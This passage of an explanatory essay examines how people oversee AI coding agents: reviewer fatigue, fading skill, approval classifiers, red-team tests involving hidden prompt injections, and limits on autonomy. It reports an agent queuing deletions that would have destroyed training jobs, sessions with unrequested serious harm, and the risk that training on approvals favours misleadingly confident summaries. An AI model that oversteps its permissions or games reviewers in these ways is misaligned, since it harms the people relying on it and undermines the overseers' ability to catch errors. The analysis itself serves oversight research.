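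An engineer who runs ten coding agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. If each agent asks a question every 40 minutes and each question takes two minutes to answer, answering them takes half of the engineer's time. If a database they all depend on goes down, all ten may ask at once, and the last one gets its answer after 20 minutes.

### Skills that fade without practice

A night's sleep cures fatigue, and a queue eventually clears. Lost skill takes much longer to recover. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in industrial control rooms and cockpits:

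1. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with what the machine can't handle.
2. People stay skilled by practising, and they know the state of a system because they work with it.
3. Somebody who only watches the machine gets little practice and loses track of what it is doing.

Operators are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which their help is most needed. The pilots of Air France flight 447, for example, had little practice at flying by hand in the conditions they faced.

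Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who supervise AI agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who has left the company's storage to an agent for two years may no longer know which folders the accounts department uses, and would need to know this to stop the wrong deletion. A beginner who has always worked with an agent may never have learned it. They also cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

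A further risk arises if developers train models on people's approvals. A tired reviewer tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries over careful ones without anybody intending it, and the next reviewer will find problems even harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have measured it in a deployed agent.

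The evidence that supervising agents causes people to lose skill is preliminary. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts or from studies of people who used AI for their own tasks. One such study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that an engineer catches fewer harmful commands after a year of supervising an agent.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents, though it doesn't show that they can't.

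Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, or because they noticed less. Either would lower the number of interventions. The success rate is not an independent check, because a Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded.

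### Supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give the needs of the people who oversee agents as much weight as the agents' abilities. The case for this is strong where monitoring falls short, because a person who knows the business may recognise a kind of harm that nobody has specified, as the accountant did when the sales exports disappeared. Every other arrangement also depends on such people, who have to write the rules that a classifier applies and decide the cases it can't. And reviewers often fail for reasons that an employer can change, such as a confusing screen, a rushed schedule or a target that rewards speed.

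The proposed remedies depend on the problem. To reduce fatigue, an employer can enforce breaks, share long jobs between shifts, and have the agent finish a whole piece of work before it asks for a review, so that an engineer reads one list of changes instead of 40 separate commands. To preserve skill, people can regularly do the underlying work without AI. For example, an engineer might clear out one server in ten by hand, which takes some time but helps them keep track of what is on the servers.

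An employer can also look for signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The reviewer may no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses a planted error can take a break or switch to another task.

Such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use them to judge performance. Reviewers could also learn to satisfy them without doing the review, for example by leaving a request open for a minute without reading it if they know that the system records the length of each review. Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper calls for tests of how well they work with agents.

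Better support does not remove the limit on how many decisions a person can review. Even a rested reviewer with a good screen can do only about 240 two-minute reviews in eight hours. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, and their proposals include limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. They object to companies that hand over the routine decisions and then neglect the people left with the hard ones.

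### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used the classifier described earlier. People set the policy it applies. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Customers can add their own rules, including "hard denies", which forbid an action even if a user asks for it.

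The argument for this arrangement is that the realistic alternative to the classifier is often a person who clicks without reading, or nobody at all. Users approve 97% of individual requests, and many have switched the requests off. Anthropic reports that the payroll software company Gusto adopted the classifier because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. A classifier doesn't tire, and it leaves people free to examine plans. Anthropic also found that business users of the classifier produce about 25% more code changes.

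At Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes in about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows that the classifier can catch such commands, but not how often it does.

Outside tests are more informative. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

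A second test is less informative about the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without any permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

The classifier also did better in the comparison of flagged sessions described earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of its sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7. The classifier's rate was lower at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

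However, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the company doesn't report what share of all sessions its safety systems flagged in each group. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 sessions with the classifier, there would be about 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in the manual group and 7.2 in the other, and the classifier's advantage would disappear. The true flagging rates might equally make the advantage larger. Given this and the limits mentioned earlier, the comparison is weak evidence that the classifier prevents harm, but better evidence against the idea that manual approval is clearly safer.

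Relying on one classifier is also risky because any kind of command it wrongly approves gets through for every customer at once, whereas a thousand separate reviewers are unlikely to share exactly the same blind spot. The policy depends on who writes it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing different reviewers. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. People might differ less, but a company that tells a classifier to approve "routine" actions still has to decide whose definition of routine to use.

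### Limiting autonomy to what people can oversee

Companies normally decide how many agents they want and then look for people to supervise them, but they could instead start with how much work their reviewers can handle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, based on the level of risk and the time period. If requests exceed that load, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

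The best argument for limiting how many agents a company runs is that it has no good reason to trust work it can't check. If its staff can properly oversee 50 agents, running 100 may leave all of them poorly supervised, because the extra requests tire the same reviewers. A limit also leaves spare capacity for a surge in requests and time for people to practise.

Suppose a reviewer can do four hours of careful work a day and spends two minutes on each request, which allows 120 requests a day. A job like the one on the storage server produces about 21 requests, counting the six actions on the approval list and 15 false alarms, so one reviewer can supervise five such jobs a day. To run 20 a day, the company needs four reviewers or a monitor that raises far fewer false alarms.

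The limit doesn't have to cover every action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible, which would be two or three of the 300 on the storage server. A company could require approval for those and still leave the agent a lot of freedom. But the estimate comes from a model that classified each action in isolation, and some actions that look reversible may not be.

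The obvious objection to the limit is that it slows work down. A competitor that ignores it will get more done, at least until something goes wrong, and patients may suffer if a hospital's agent has to wait for an overworked reviewer. Because the limit counts requests, a company can also meet it without improving anything, by making its agents ask less often or not at all. Reid and colleagues partly guard against this by also tracking how many planted errors the reviewers catch. They suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time, which would show how many errors they miss because of the load.

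Pausing an agent also has to be safe. Waymo's cars were already paused when they blocked the junctions, and suspending the service helped only as the company removed them from the road. An agent that may have to stop without warning needs a safe stopping point, which is the kerb for a car and the end of a complete step for a database job.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Organisations can raise the limit on an agent's autonomy as evidence accumulates. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes levels they can authorise. At level A1, the agent does a narrow task only when a person asks for it. At A3, it carries out multi-step jobs under supervision, and any action it takes without approval must be reversible or otherwise protected against harm. At A4, it pursues a goal by itself within fixed limits. According to the paper, most real uses will probably stay between A1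 and A3.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) adds rules for moving between levels and applies them to each skill separately, so an agent could be free to compress old logs but still need approval to delete a folder. The agent at first only observes. To move beyond the first working level, it needs evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person. If the quality of its work drops, the system moves it down automatically. Making promotion slower than demotion is sensible, because an agent promoted by mistake can destroy data, which is worse than the time lost to a mistaken demotion.

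An agent's clean record is weaker evidence of safety when its reviewers miss harmful actions. By the rule of three, finding no harmful action among 3,000 suggests, with 95% confidence, that at most about one in 1,000 is harmful. That holds only if the reviewers would have noticed the harmful ones. If they catch 13.6% of them, the same record is consistent with a rate of up to about seven in 1,000. An agent whose tired supervisor approves everything will also have a clean record, and may be given more autonomy because of it.

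An organisation can reduce this risk by giving agents more autonomy based on outcomes, such as whether anybody later needed a deleted file, or on a smaller sample of decisions that somebody has reviewed carefully. Neither method helps predict how an agent will act in situations it hasn't yet faced, since a thousand good decisions about temporary files are little evidence that its first decision about financial records will be good.

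### Is delegated approval still human oversight?

If a classifier approves nearly everything an agent does, it is fair to ask whether people still oversee the agent. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Human oversight requires people who are prepared to monitor a system and able to step in, but they need not approve every action.
2. When a classifier approves routine actions, people still decide what it may approve.
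3. Somebody is in a position to step in when the classifier gets it wrong.
4. Their stepping in substantially reduces the risk.

The premise about what oversight requires is well supported. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce risks. By this definition, an overseer need not approve every decision, and an engineer who approves 300 commands without reading them isn't overseeing them. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and argue that approving each action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. People can still be "on the loop", monitoring and handling exceptions, or "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall results.

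The premise is weaker for decisions about people. Under the ICO's draft guidance, each significant decision counts as solely automated unless a person takes part in it. If an agent refused a loan and a classifier approved the refusal, the decision would still be solely automated, however well people had written the classifier's policy. An applicant who wants a hearing needs a person to consider their individual case.

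The people who decide what the classifier may approve don't necessarily know the work. A user who never opens the settings works under Anthropic's default rules. The classifier also sets aside some rules that users write, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let commands skip the check. This is probably good for safety, but it means that Anthropic's staff make much of the policy, and they can't know which folder a company's accountant needs. The classifier then has to interpret the rules. When it decides whether "free up space" permits deleting old spreadsheets, it makes a judgement that no person has made.

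Whether anyone can step in depends on how people use the agent. A developer who watches it work and interrupts one turn in eleven clearly can. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. If nobody is watching overnight, nobody can stop the agent from taking an action. This hardly matters for changes that take effect only after review, but a morning review is too late to prevent a deletion or a message to a customer.

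In the Waymo case, the remote assistants answered the cars' questions but were not watching the fleet, so they were not overseers in the sense of *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The people who suspended the service were overseers, because they could see that the requests had surged and had the power to stop the cars. They took about 55 minutes to do so.

The premise that stepping in reduces the risk has the least evidence. Anthropic's data show that experienced users interrupt more often, but don't measure how much harm those interruptions prevent. If this premise or the one before it fails, the arrangement is an automated safeguard that follows rules people have written, not human oversight. It can still be a good choice, since it may be safer than a person who approves commands without reading them.

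An organisation can test whether people stop its own agents in time. In a sample of running sessions, some during the day and some at night, it could stage a harmless action that looks harmful and record how often and how quickly somebody stops the agent. If the agent usually finishes before anyone reacts, the organisation is relying on the classifier alone to block actions that can't be undone.
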